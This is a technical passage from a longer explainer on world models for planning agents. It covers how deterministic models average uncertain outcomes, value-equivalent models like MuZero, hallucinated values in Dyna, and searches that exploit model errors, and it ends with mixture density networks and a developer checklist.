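MuZero avoids the need for linearity by training its model to predict the right rewards, values and action choices rather than to match the next state. Such a model aims at value equivalence, which *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) describes as predicting the correct value updates for a given set of policies and value functions, so it can get everything else wrong.

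A model of this kind can be deterministic even if the world is not. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that, under certain conditions, there is always a single next state whose value equals the expected value of the possible next states. Suppose the penalty for overtaking on the left falls smoothly from 100 when the cyclist is at −2 m to 0 when she is at +2 m. The expected penalty is 50, and at some position between the two the penalty is also 50. A model that predicts this position gives the planner the correct expected penalty. The position need not be the mean, or one that the cyclist could occupy next.

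The general proof works the same way. An expected value can't lie below the lowest possible value or above the highest. If the value function is continuous and the state space is connected, with no gaps between regions, then some state has exactly that expected value, by the intermediate value theorem. The rest of the proof shows that a function can pick one such state for every starting point, and that this function minimises the value-based loss. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) had made the argument earlier in *λ-models*, noting that agents such as Dreamer need stochastic models because their training objective covers the whole distribution of next states, whereas a value-based loss needs only one expectation.

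The proof depends on several conditions that real tasks can violate. If the penalty jumps from 0 to 100 on contact, no position has a penalty of 50. A board game has no positions halfway between two others, and DeepMind's later Stochastic MuZero models chance events explicitly. The proof also assumes that the encoder gives every state its own latent vector, but practical encoders discard information.

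The result covers only one step. A second prediction starts from the stand-in, and what follows the stand-in may have a different average value from what follows the real outcomes. The result also holds for only one value function at a time. A position that correctly represents the risk of overtaking on the left may not represent the risk of overtaking on the right, so a new task may need a different prediction. The result shows that a suitable model exists, but Voelcker and colleagues warn that learning it may still be very hard.

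The dependence on a particular policy is a problem even in deterministic environments. He et al. trained MuZero on three such environments, Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. The learned model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate policies, and its accuracy fell the further a policy departed from the one that had collected the data. This limits how much planning can improve on what the agent already does. MuZero still played better with planning than without, partly because its search favours actions that its policy network already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those actions.

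### Where the training losses disagree

A loss based only on values gives a network little to learn from early in training, when the value estimates are poor. Many successors to MuZero therefore add a squared-error loss between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the state that actually followed. This brings back the averaging. The value-based loss is lowest at a state with the right value, and the squared-error loss is lowest at the mean latent state. Voelcker and colleagues show that the two agree only if

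E[V(z′)] = V(E[z′]),

which holds for all distributions of outcomes only when the value function V is affine, that is, linear plus a constant. This is in effect Wan and colleagues' condition again. In the smooth version of the cyclist problem, the mean is 0 m, and the losses agree only if the penalty at 0 m happens to be 50. Otherwise training settles on a compromise that minimises neither.

A stochastic model can represent several possible futures instead of their average, but the usual value-based loss penalizes variation in the values of those futures. This loss compares the value of one next state sampled from the model with the value of the real next state. Averaged over samples, it equals the squared error in the expected value, plus the variance of the values that the model produces, plus a constant. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model less varied than the world.

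Suppose the cyclist goes left 70% of the time, and overtaking on the left carries a penalty of 100 if she goes left and 0 if she doesn't. Samples from a correct model differ from the real outcome 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time, so its loss is 0.42 × 100² = 4,200. A model that always predicts left is wrong only 30% of the time, so its loss is 3,000, even though its expected penalty is 100 instead of the correct 70. Voelcker and colleagues call such a loss uncalibrated, meaning that a wrong model can minimize it. They correct it by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting that variance from the loss. In the example, this lowers the correct model's loss to 2,100 and leaves the other model's at 3,000.

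Even with the correction, the loss is unsuitable for training the value function, which is how MuZero uses it. If the model samples "left" while the real cyclist goes right, the loss trains the value of "left" on the reward that followed "right". This pulls the values of the two states closer together, even if the model is perfect. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss for the model alone and training the value function by ordinary methods, which compare each state with its own successor. A deterministic model has the advantage of avoiding both problems.

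On 1,000 small random problems with 50 states each, the correction gave the most accurate values except where the problems were nearly deterministic. A second experiment compared a deterministic latent model with one that outputs a Gaussian distribution, using seven control tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. On the humanoid tasks, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training, but the best results overall came from a deterministic model whose value-based loss did not update the value function. On the dog tasks, the stochastic models did better, and the correction mattered less.

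We can learn little about averaging from these control tasks because the simulator is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that stochastic models help on these tasks by making it harder for the value function to exploit errors in the model. A single Gaussian also has only one peak, so it could not have represented two separate futures even if the tasks had contained them.

### Discarding what cannot be predicted

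The other main defence of deterministic models is that they don't have to predict every detail. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, for whom the movements of nearby cars matter but the exact positions of leaves on roadside trees do not. A model that predicts pixels has to predict both. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which encodes the present and the future separately and predicts the future's encoding from the present's. Training rewards encodings that are both informative and predictable, so the encoder can leave out details such as the positions of the leaves.

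If the encoder drops a random detail such as the leaves, the model doesn't have to average it. Even if the encoder keeps the leaves, averaging them does little harm. The agent's actions don't affect them, so their error adds the same amount to the latent distance for every plan, as the noise did in the linear-quadratic problem.

Deterministic models built on this idea plan well on standard benchmarks. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report that DINO-WM reached the goal in all 50 trials of a maze task and in 92% of trials in each of two other tasks, pushing a block and passing through a door in a wall. A planner that modeled the whole distribution did no better on the same tasks, succeeding in 100%, 90% and 90% of trials, though it was several times faster. Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel, which is simpler than DINO-WM, beat it at pushing blocks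 and steering a two-jointed arm, came slightly behind it at moving a cube, and did worse at moving between two rooms. LeWorldModel completes a plan in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. In these tasks the agent's actions largely determine what happens, so a stochastic model would add complexity for little benefit.

The argument that encoders discard unpredictable detail applies better to some of these models than to others. LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together, so the prediction loss can push the encoder to drop such detail. DINO-WM uses a frozen image encoder, and planners based on V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta, use a frozen video encoder. Prediction errors can't change what those encoders keep. These planners' success on benchmarks is therefore evidence that planning in latent space works, but not that the encoder removes the uncertainty.

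### A fork that matters to the task

The encoder can safely discard the motion of leaves, but not which side the cyclist takes. If it discards her side, her two possible positions have the same latent vector. The prediction is then perfect, but the planner can't distinguish a collision from a clear road. If the encoder keeps her side, a deterministic predictor trained with squared error outputs the average of the two vectors. Training without a task provides no way to separate details that matter for planning from those that don't. The prediction loss depends on how much a detail varies, not on how much harm an error would cause, so a large tree moving in the wind can contribute more to the loss than a small cyclist.

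LeCun's 2022 proposal, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, allows for several plausible futures, as when a car approaches a fork in the road. Besides the encoder, the architecture has a latent variable, an extra input that supplies what the present does not reveal, such as which road the car takes. Varying this input produces the different futures. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM omit it, so they implement only part of the proposal. Later papers in the same line of work object to the omission. *VJEPA* (2026) accepts that planning in latent space can match or beat planning with models that reconstruct images, but criticises deterministic regression for not modelling uncertainty about future states. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026) argues that a decision may depend on the structure of the uncertainty as well as its size.

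Hu and colleagues measured how much a fork reduces planning success. They changed the door task so that the wall had two identical-looking doors, of which only one was open, and the agent could not see which. The goal lay just beyond the wall, between the doors. DINO-WM, trained on data from this version, reached the goal in 38% of 50 trials, down from 92% in the original task. A second planner, which scored each plan by its probability of reaching the goal, succeeded in 86%. When they kept the second planner's model but scored plans by the distance from their mean outcome to the goal, success fell to 42%, so most of the difference between the two planners comes from how they score plans rather than from the network.

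The advantage of scoring by likelihood over scoring by distance grew as it became less certain which door would be open. The advantage was zero when the same door was always open, and 12, 31 and 44 percentage points when that door was open 90%, 70% and 50% of the time.

The planner was too conservative here. It chose to stop at the wall opposite the goal because that point was closer to the goal than the mean of getting through and hitting the wall. Better predictions alone would not have corrected this. The expected squared distance of a risky plan equals the squared distance of its mean outcome plus the variance of its outcomes, so a planner that sampled both futures and averaged their squared distances would have rated the attempt even lower. The task rewards reaching the goal, and squared distance is a poor substitute for that when a plan may either succeed or fail.

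Hu and colleagues built the two-door task to expose this weakness, so it doesn't show how often the weakness matters elsewhere. Their results on CALVIN, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, are more informative. With the same predictor, scoring by likelihood completed 46% of 1,011 tasks, while scoring by distance to the mean completed 32%. The gain was 22 percentage points in the one-third of tasks where the model's sampled futures differed most, and 4 points in the one-third where they differed least. *EpicWorldModel* uses a model that samples several futures and reports success rates up to 22% higher than LeWorldModel's. However, its planner also seeks out uncertain regions to explore them, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of better predictions.

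### A checklist

A developer can work through the following questions in order and stop as soon as one of them settles the matter.

1. Do outcomes still differ once the model knows the action and as much history as the agent can provide? If they don't, a deterministic model is enough.
2. Do the differences affect any cost, or which action would be best next? If they are like the leaves, the model can average or drop them.
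3. Does the planner's cost measure what the task rewards? If the task rewards only success, replace a squared distance before blaming the model.
4. Is the cost linear in the predicted features, or quadratic with a spread that no action changes? If so, plan on the mean. For rollouts of several steps, check that the dynamics are linear as well.
5. Does a value function score the predictions? If it is linear in the features, a one-step expectation model is enough, as long as the agent stores values for states and not for actions. If it is not linear, a deterministic model trained on values may do, but it needs checking again whenever the policy or the task changes.
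6. How large are the gaps between expected and predicted cost for the actions that compete for first place? If they differ by less than the margin between those actions, the ranking holds. If they differ by more, restart a simulator from saved states, count how often the first choice changes and add up what the wrong choices cost.
7. Could a wrong choice be irreversible, like stepping onto thin ice? Check those situations separately even if the average loss is small, because replanning cannot undo the mistake.

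## How planning goes wrong on averaged predictions

Averaged predictions can mislead a planner in several ways. The planner may score a state that cannot occur, or let that score distort the values of possible states. It may credit an action for a good outcome that was due to luck. It may also search so extensively for a high-scoring plan that it finds the plans the model overrates most. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to know the symptoms of each.

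### Scoring a state that never occurs

A value function learns from states that the agent has visited. If the model predicts a state that never occurs, no experience has corrected the function's estimate of its value, but the planner uses that estimate anyway. In *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) show the consequences with a small task they built called Go-Right.

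The agent starts at the left end of a corridor, ten steps from a prize location at the right end. Each step right gives a reward of -1, and each step left gives 0. A status light switches between three intensities. If it is at full intensity when the agent enters the prize location, the agent wins, two prize lights come on, and every further move to the right gives a reward of 3. Otherwise the prize lights flash in a pattern that never has both on, and the agent has to step out and try again. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trip is worthwhile for an agent that wins on its first entry, because its later rewards, discounted to the start, total about 10.5 and the penalties for getting there total about 6.5.

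Nothing in Go-Right is random. The next intensity of the status light depends on the last two, but the model receives only the current one, after which each of the three possible intensities is equally frequent. Given only the model's inputs, the agent has a one-in-three chance of winning when it enters the prize location. The model minimizes squared error by predicting that each prize light will be at one third of its full intensity. The real lights are either off or on, so the agent never observes this state. Its value table treats any intensity below 0.5 as off, so in the model the agent never wins.

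After each real step, the agent in this experiment estimates the value of its action from that step alone, then with one simulated step added, then with two, and so on, and averages these estimates. With up to four simulated steps, the agent never learned to go right. Shortening the rollouts, which developers often do when a model is inaccurate, helped only slightly, and an agent that used a single simulated step also failed. Q-learning, which uses no model, learned a good policy, and an agent with a perfect model learned faster still.

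Replacing the average with random samples did not help either. Talvitie and colleagues tried a model that samples each prize light separately, with the correct probability of 1/3. It turns both lights on in only 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 of its samples, although the agent wins a third of the time. They then added eight more prize lights, which leaves the task unchanged, and the modelled chance of winning fell to 1/3¹⁰ = 1/59,049. About 98% of the samples then showed some lights on and others off, which never happens on entry. Samples are useful only if the model preserves the dependencies between variables. A model that sampled all the lights jointly would predict a win a third of the time.

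The main symptom is an agent that does worse with the model than without it, even when it simulates only one step. To confirm the cause, a developer can compare the value of each predicted state with the value of the state that actually followed in recorded transitions. Plotting the predictions may also reveal the problem. In Go-Right, the plot would show many prize lights at an intensity of 1/3, which never occurs in the recordings.

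### False values that spread

In Dyna, each planning update moves the value of one state towards the value of another, so a false value can spread. In *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models*, Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2024) call the values of unreachable or rarely visited states "hallucinated". They hypothesize that an agent learns worse if its updates move the values of real states towards those of simulated ones.

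They compared four versions of Dyna. The model predicts either forwards, to the next state, or backwards, to the previous one. The update uses either the value of the very next state, or the sum of the rewards along the whole simulated sequence plus the value of its final state.

| Version | Whose value changes | Whose value the update relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | Each state along the rollout | The next simulated state |
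| Forward, multi-step | The real starting state | The last simulated state |
| Backward, one-step | Each simulated earlier state | The state after it, often simulated |
| Backward, multi-step | Each simulated earlier state | The real state at the end |

Only the backward multi-step version always relies on the value of a real state. The backward one-step version also does if it stops after one step, so Aminmansour and colleagues tested that variant too.

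The first test was BorderWorld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border of cells that the agent cannot enter. The agents received a model that was perfect except for one deliberate error, which let them enter the border in simulation. All values started at 1, so the border looked attractive. The three versions that rely on simulated values collected a little reward early on and then stopped improving. Cells next to the border had acquired high values, and the agents headed there instead of to the goal. The other two versions avoided this, and the backward multi-step version earned the most reward.

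Aminmansour and colleagues then tested the versions on three standard benchmarks, Catcher, Puddleworld and Cartpole, without adding any errors. They trained a neural network with squared error on 100,000 transitions and kept it fixed. In Catcher and Puddleworld, the three versions that rely on simulated values did worse than Q-learning, so planning had made the agents worse. The backward multi-step version did best overall. The backward one-step version did worse than Q-learning in Puddleworld, probably because it spreads information about rewards too slowly. Cartpole fits the hypothesis less well, because every version except the forward multi-step one beat Q-learning. Aminmansour and colleagues suggest that the pole starts out balanced, so short updates close to real experience are already useful.

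Updating the model while the agent learned narrowed some of these gaps but did not remove the problem. The agent pursues options whose value is overestimated and gathers data that can correct the model, but it avoids options whose value is underestimated, so those errors can persist.

The experiments support the hypothesis, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from averaging. The error in BorderWorld was deliberate, and the networks in the benchmarks may have been wrong for other reasons. Backward multi-step updates also spread reward information quickly, which may explain part of their advantage. A backward model trained with squared error can average too, since several earlier states may lead to the same state. But an impossible earlier state does less harm, because the update changes the impossible state's value instead of copying that value to a real state.

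A developer can suspect hallucinated values if the agent keeps returning to places that the value function rates highly but where the agent gets no reward. If switching to backward multi-step updates solves the problem, that supports the diagnosis.

### Using the model only where it is reliable

An agent can limit the damage by giving less weight to simulated results when the model is uncertain, an approach called selective planning. In the version that Talvitie and colleagues tested, the value estimate that ends at step i of the rollout gets a weight proportional to

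exp(−uᵢ/τ),

where uᵢ is its uncertainty and τ sets how strongly uncertainty counts. The estimate from the real step alone has an uncertainty of zero. If τ is very small, the agent uses almost nothing else and behaves like Q-learning. If τ is very large, it trusts all the estimates equally.

The results depend on how the agent measures uncertainty. An earlier method adds up the variances of the predicted state variables. In Go-Right the status light is unpredictable at every step, although it seldom affects the value, so this measure makes the whole model look unreliable. The agent performed like Q-learning.

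Measuring uncertainty in the value estimates themselves works better. Talvitie and colleagues drew 10 or 40 rollouts from the sampling model and computed the variance of the resulting estimates. With two prize lights, the agent could use the model effectively, and 40 rollouts worked better than 10. With ten lights, the agent did worse than Q-learning. Wins were so rare in the samples that the estimates hardly varied, and this low variance made the model look reliable where it was least accurate.

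The range, which is the highest estimate minus the lowest, depends less on the model's probabilities than the variance does. It also gave better results with two lights, and with ten lights when the agent drew 40 rollouts. But the range can only reflect a win if at least one rollout contains it. Each rollout has a 1/59,049 chance of containing a win, so about 0.07% of sets of 40 rollouts contain a win. With ten lights, the agent still did worse than Q-learning.

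Bounding-box inference computes the range without sampling. It stores the lowest and highest possible values of each state variable, which together form a box. At each step it finds the actions that could be best somewhere in the box, then computes a new box large enough to contain every state that could follow. The uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates that the boxes allow. A prize light can be anywhere from off to on, however unlikely a win is, so adding lights does not change the result. With two lights this method did about as well as the sampled range, and it did not get worse with ten.

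The method treats the variables as if they could all reach their extremes at once, so the boxes can be too wide. The agent then uses the model less than it could. The problem is worse in neural networks because each layer can widen the box further. With ten lights and learned networks, bounding boxes still beat Q-learning, but by less than with hand-written models. Sampling did better than expected in this test because the networks' errors happened to produce a large variance. With ten lights and learned regression trees, both sampling methods failed, but bounding boxes beat Q-learning.

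The ranking was less clear in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm. Agents that trusted every prediction did worse than Q-learning, and those that used bounding boxes did about as well as it. With regression trees, agents did best using the variance of the predicted states, which had not helped in Go-Right, and Talvitie and colleagues don't know why. No measure is best in every task. An agent can use these measures to decide when to fall back on real experience, but they don't correct the predictions.

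### Crediting actions with good luck

An average can also mislead because it covers the wrong cases. Some models receive the starting state and a list of actions, but not what the agent observes in between. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) calls these partial models and includes MuZero's model among them.

A task called AvoidFuzzyBear illustrates the problem. The agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns 0. An agent that looks before it acts will hug the teddy and run from the grizzly, which earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, so it should stay at home.

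Suppose the training data come from an agent that makes the right choice in the forest 90% of the time. Then 90% of the recorded hugs involve a teddy, and their average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. A model that receives only the actions predicts 0.85 for "visit the forest, then hug", so the planner goes to the forest. But an agent that committed to a hug in advance would earn only 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. The model's prediction is too high because hugs are correlated with teddies in the data, but deciding to hug doesn't affect which bear is in the forest.

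Rezende and colleagues describe this as a confusion between observing an action and choosing it. Let b be the kind of bear and r the reward. The two quantities are

p(r | hug) = Σ_b p(b | hug) p(r | b, hug)

p(r | do(hug)) = Σ_b p(b) p(r | b, hug),

where do(hug) means that the agent hugs whatever it meets. More data bring the model closer to the first quantity, whereas a planner that fixes its actions in advance needs the second. Better behaviour in the data makes the error larger. If the recorded agent makes the right choice with probability q, the model predicts a reward of 1.5q − 0.5 for hugging, which exceeds the reward for staying at home once q is above 73%.

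The second formula is limited too, because it gives 0.25 for hugging and 0 for running, although an agent that looks first earns 0.5. Rezende and colleagues therefore give the model the action the agent intended before random exploration changed it. An agent that intends to hug has probably seen a teddy. Exploration sometimes overrides the intention at random, so the model can also learn what happens when the agent does something else. In the 90% example, the agent intends to hug half the time, and hugging then earns 0.85 on average. The other half of the time, running is better and earns 0. The forest is therefore worth 0.425, and the planner correctly stays at home.

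In the experiments, a tree search with the ordinary partial model kept choosing the forest. An agent that learned from simulated experience earned less than 0.6, although the model predicted more. Both agents behaved correctly once the model included the intended action. The ordinary model also led to lower scores in MiniPacman, a maze game with randomly moving ghosts.

MuZero's search did better with the ordinary model than Rezende and colleagues expected, so they examined its search trees. The value estimate after the first action is correct, because the model starts from the actual state in which the agent takes that action. Visiting the forest therefore starts with a low value, which makes the search less likely to explore it further. The policy network has the same effect, unless visiting the forest is already the most likely action. MuZero also averages values over the tree, so the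 correct first estimate loses its influence only after many simulations. When Rezende and colleagues added explicit chance events, the search became shallower and relied more on that estimate. These features reduce the error but don't remove its cause.

The same confusion can arise whenever the data come from someone who had information that the model lacks. For example, human drivers who see the cyclist glance right may overtake on the left. A model that misses the glance then learns that overtaking on the left is safe. One symptom is that predicted rewards increasingly exceed actual rewards as the agent improves. A more direct test is to change a later action and check whether the prediction of an earlier event changes. It should not, because nothing the agent does after meeting a bear can affect which bear it met.

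### Searching until the model is wrong

A search for the best-scoring plan favours plans that the model overrates, and averaging possible futures is one cause of overrating. *MDN-VJEPA* points out that a mean prediction can look harmless but hide a rare, serious failure. If a plan has a 2% chance of sending a robot over a ledge, the mean predicted position is only 2% of the way from the safe outcome to the fall.

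Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how a longer search affects plans. They used DINO-WM in a task where the agent must pass through a door in a wall, and executed the planner's current plan after every round of the cross-entropy method. The success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The difference in true cost between two candidates was about 85% of the predicted difference at round 10, but only 44% at round 20.

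The cause in this task was an error in the training data, not averaging. The stored positions showed the agent moving half as far as it did in the images, so the model underestimated its movements. Fine-tuning on corrected positions raised success to 82%. The experiment is still relevant because it shows how effectively a search finds a systematic error. But long searches are not always harmful. Of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

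Looking for unusual predicted states didn't catch these plans, because the predicted end states of nearly all the failing plans were as close to the training data as real images were. Penalising plans on which five separately trained predictors disagreed raised success from 39% to 61%. Success reached 76% with a different check, in which a small network infers the actions from the predicted states and the planner penalises plans whose own actions don't match. This check helped all seven planners that had the problem, but success was lower with it in several of the other cases.

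Another approach is to keep the search close to recorded behaviour. In a block-pushing example from Pham and Bera (2026), *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, the cross-entropy method found a plan with a lower latent cost than an expert's (4.40 against 4.75), but its largest action was 2.32 times the expert's. Pham and Bera's planner starts from actions proposed by a network trained on recordings, refines them by gradient descent and limits their size. Across four tasks with LeWorldModel, this raised average success from 77% to 91%. Adding a second check, which decodes the predicted physical state and compares it with the goal, raised it to 96.5%. These results do not show which part of the new search mattered most.

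Squared error can also make it harder to tell good plans from bad ones. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran many action sequences from the same starting state and measured how each outcome differed from the average outcome. If g is the size of the predicted differences relative to the real ones, and c is how well their directions agree (1 is perfect), the relative squared error is 1 + g² − 2gc. This is the same formula that applied to the faded weather maps. For a given positive c, the error is lowest at g = c. If c is 0.5, the model minimises its loss by predicting differences half their real size, and other errors can then change the ranking of plans more easily.

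Min and colleagues found that total error is a poor guide to this problem. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, most of the error was common to all actions. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the differences between actions improved the ranking more than correcting the common error, even though it left more total error. A separate study with LeWorldModel found the opposite in two tasks, so a developer has to measure both kinds of error.

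Tian and colleagues' test is a practical way to detect this failure. A developer runs the planner on about 50 problems in a simulator, executes its plan after every round and counts the problems that it solves in one round but fails in a later one. If success and predicted cost both fall, the search is exploiting errors. If success is low from the start, the search may be at fault. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner could have avoided it with the same model, cost and computing budget.

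### Continuing from an impossible state

A rollout can turn one bad prediction into several. If the model predicts a state halfway between two outcomes, that state becomes the next input. A network trained only on real observations was given no examples of what follows such a state, so its next prediction may be arbitrary.

In *CARE-WM*, Lin and Zhao (2026) measured how much LeWorldModel's error grows when it works from its own predictions. In the block-pushing task, its squared error was 0.00135 when it received encodings of real observations. After five rounds of feeding its predictions back in, the error at the same target time was 0.0373, about 28 times as large. When they trained the model partly on its own predictions, the error with real inputs hardly changed, but the error after five rounds fell by a third, to 0.0251, and planning success rose from 84% to 92%. Success reached 97%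 when they also adjusted how strongly training regularises the encodings.

Ordinary prediction errors can grow this way too, so the increase does not prove that the model was averaging. Training a model on its own predictions does not stop it from averaging. With a squared-error loss, the model learns to predict the average of later states from an averaged state. The rollout becomes more consistent but still contains a single future.

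An unrealistic rollout can still lead to a good plan. *VPFlow* (2026) trained a world model to predict values instead of states and tested it in a simulated maze. The predicted latent states drifted from those along the real path, but the agent could still reach the goal. This agrees with the theory behind MuZero, in which a predicted state needs only the right value. Developers should therefore compare rollouts that use real inputs with rollouts that use fed-back predictions, as Lin and Zhao did, and check the predicted costs as well as the states. If the states drift but the ranking of plans stays the same, the rollout is good enough for that task.

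## Predicting a mixture of outcomes

A network can avoid averaging incompatible outcomes by outputting several candidates, each with its own probability and spread. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) introduced this design for problems with several correct answers whose average is wrong.

One of Bishop's examples was a robot arm with two links, which can often reach the same point with its elbow bent up or down. A network trained on squared error averaged the joint angles of the two solutions, which straightened the elbow and put the hand at the outer edge of its range. The network's typical error was 0.058, for an arm one unit long when straight. He then trained a mixture density network that predicted two candidate solutions and used the more probable one, which reduced the error to 0.005.

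### How the components separate

A mixture density network describes the outcome y that follows an input x as a weighted sum of m Gaussians, called components:

p(y | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) N(y; μₖ(x), σₖ(x)²).

For each component, the network outputs a weight πₖ, a mean μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ. The weights sum to 1. Since the weights depend on the input x, the network can put almost all the weight on one component when the outcome is clear and divide it among components when several outcomes are likely. If a state has c numbers and each of the m components has a single standard deviation, the network needs (c + 2)m outputs instead of c.

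Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, −log p(y | x), which is low when the model assigns a high probability density to the actual outcome. For the cyclist, who ends up at −2 m or +2 m with equal probability, the best single Gaussian has mean 0 m and standard deviation 2 m. Its density at either position is 0.121, so its loss is −log 0.121 = 2.11 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its density peaks at 0.199 in the middle of the lane, where she cannot be because of the branch.

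With two equally weighted components at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the density at either real position is 0.997, so the loss is about 0.00. The density at the branch is below 10⁻²¹. A planner using these components computes the correct expected penalty of 50 for overtaking on the left.

Nobody has to label which component an observation belongs to. For each observation, the gradient depends on the components' responsibilities:

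rₖ = πₖ N(y; μₖ, σₖ²) / Σⱼ πⱼ N(y; μⱼ, σⱼ²).

The responsibility rₖ is the probability that component k produced the observation, according to the current model. Bishop shows that the gradient of the loss with respect to the mean μₖ is rₖ(μₖ − y)/σₖ², so an observation mainly moves the means of the components that already explain it best. Gradient descent also raises a component's weight when its responsibility exceeds that weight.

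Suppose early in training the two means are at −0.5 and +0.5, with standard deviations of 1. When a cyclist goes to +2, the right-hand component has 88% of the responsibility and the left-hand one has 12%. When a cyclist goes to −2, the figures are reversed. Over many cyclists the components move apart, and each becomes responsible for one side.

### Temperature in World Models

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) used such a network to train agents inside a learned simulation. In one experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. An encoder compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a recurrent network predicted the next frame's numbers with a mixture of five Gaussians, which suited sudden events such as a monster starting to shoot.

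The agent found ways to exploit errors in the model. In some simulated games it moved so that the monsters never fired, or so that fireballs disappeared as they formed. These tricks did not work in the real game. The agent could also read the recurrent network's internal state, which made such errors easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber made cheating harder by raising a temperature τ that controls how random the simulation is. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026), which applies the same kind of network to a model of a visual system, describes how τ rescales the scores that determine the component weights and changes the standard deviations by a factor of √τ. Dividing those scores by τ makes unlikely components rarer when τ is below 1 and more common when it is above 1. If one of two components has a weight of 10%, the model samples it 13% of the time at τ = 1.15, but only about three times in ten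 billion at τ = 0.1.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At τ = 0.1 the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, because the model could not jump to the component in which fireballs appear. The agent's score was nearly perfect in the simulation, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which survived 210 steps. The best agent came from a simulation somewhat more random than the one the model had learned. The agent trained at τ = 1.30 survived for less time in the real game, on average, than the best agent, but it learned a less risky strategy and its results varied less.

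Raising the temperature τ above 1 deliberately distorts the model's probabilities. This can help an agent that trains in the model, but a planner that compares expected costs needs the probabilities at τ = 1. Ha and Schmidhuber compared temperature settings by the agent's scores in the real game. A developer may not be able to run such tests if the agent could cause damage.

### A mixture in a current latent model

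Yongchao Huang's *MDN-VJEPA* predicts a mixture of outcomes, using a kind of latent world model that usually predicts only one. The predictor takes the current latent state and a sequence of actions. For each mixture component, it outputs one weight for the whole trajectory, and a mean and variance for each future step. Training maximises the likelihood of the encodings of the observations that actually followed.

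Each component covers a whole trajectory because separate mixtures at each step can combine incompatible futures. A model might sample the cyclist on the left at one step, on the right at the next and on the left again after that. Independent sampling caused the same fault in Go-Right, but here it occurs across time steps. Huang tested for it on simulated videos in which an object turns down, goes straight on or turns up. When the model selected a component separately at each step, it predicted the probabilities of the three directions well, but 99.6% of its sampled trajectories switched direction at least once. None switched when it selected one component for the whole trajectory.

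A planner can use this output in three ways. It can average the components, which takes the least computation but again blends incompatible futures. It can compute the cost of each component's mean trajectory and weight the costs by πₖ, which keeps the futures separate but ignores the variation within each component. Or it can draw full samples by choosing a component at random and then a trajectory from it.

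Huang compared these options in a simulation where a robot has to get past an obstacle. The same action can take it above or below the obstacle, and the planner chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over 12 steps.

| What the planner used | Collisions | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the mixture | 55.6% | 1.20 |
| Samples from the same mixture | 0.25% | 1.16 |
| Samples from a single Gaussian | 0.00% | 1.45 |
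| Weighted trajectories with no spread | 6.0% | 1.16 |
| The simulator's true probabilities | 0.18% | 1.16 |

The first two planners used the same trained network, so their results differ only because they used its output differently. The single Gaussian also prevented collisions, because it spread probability over the whole area between the two routes and the planner detoured around that whole area. The mixture therefore made the path about 20% shorter than the Gaussian did, but no safer. The trajectories without spread kept both routes but left out the small deviations that sometimes bring the robot into contact with the obstacle.

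Another test measured how well each model matched known probabilities, using the energy distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. With two well-separated outcomes, the distance was 0.87 for a single prediction, 0.19 for a Gaussian and 0.002 for the mixture. The mixture matched best even though the Gaussian network had slightly more parameters. When the two outcomes nearly overlapped, the Gaussian did as well as the mixture or marginally better. A developer therefore gains little from a mixture unless the outcomes are separate.

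All these experiments used small simulated problems, and none trained an encoder. They show that a mixture can represent branches in a latent space that already keeps them distinct, but not that training an encoder and a mixture together on real video would produce such a space.

### When components merge or go unused

Mixtures are harder to train than the cyclist example suggests. Suppose the two components start at −0.1 and +0.1, each with a standard deviation of 2, which is the best width for a single Gaussian. The right-hand component then has a responsibility of only 52.5% for a cyclist at +2, and 47.5% for a cyclist at −2. The first cyclist pulls it right with a strength proportional to 0.525 × 1.9, and the second pulls it left in proportion to 0.475 × 2.1. Both products are 0.9975, so the component hardly moves, and the network still predicts a single wide Gaussian despite having two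 components.

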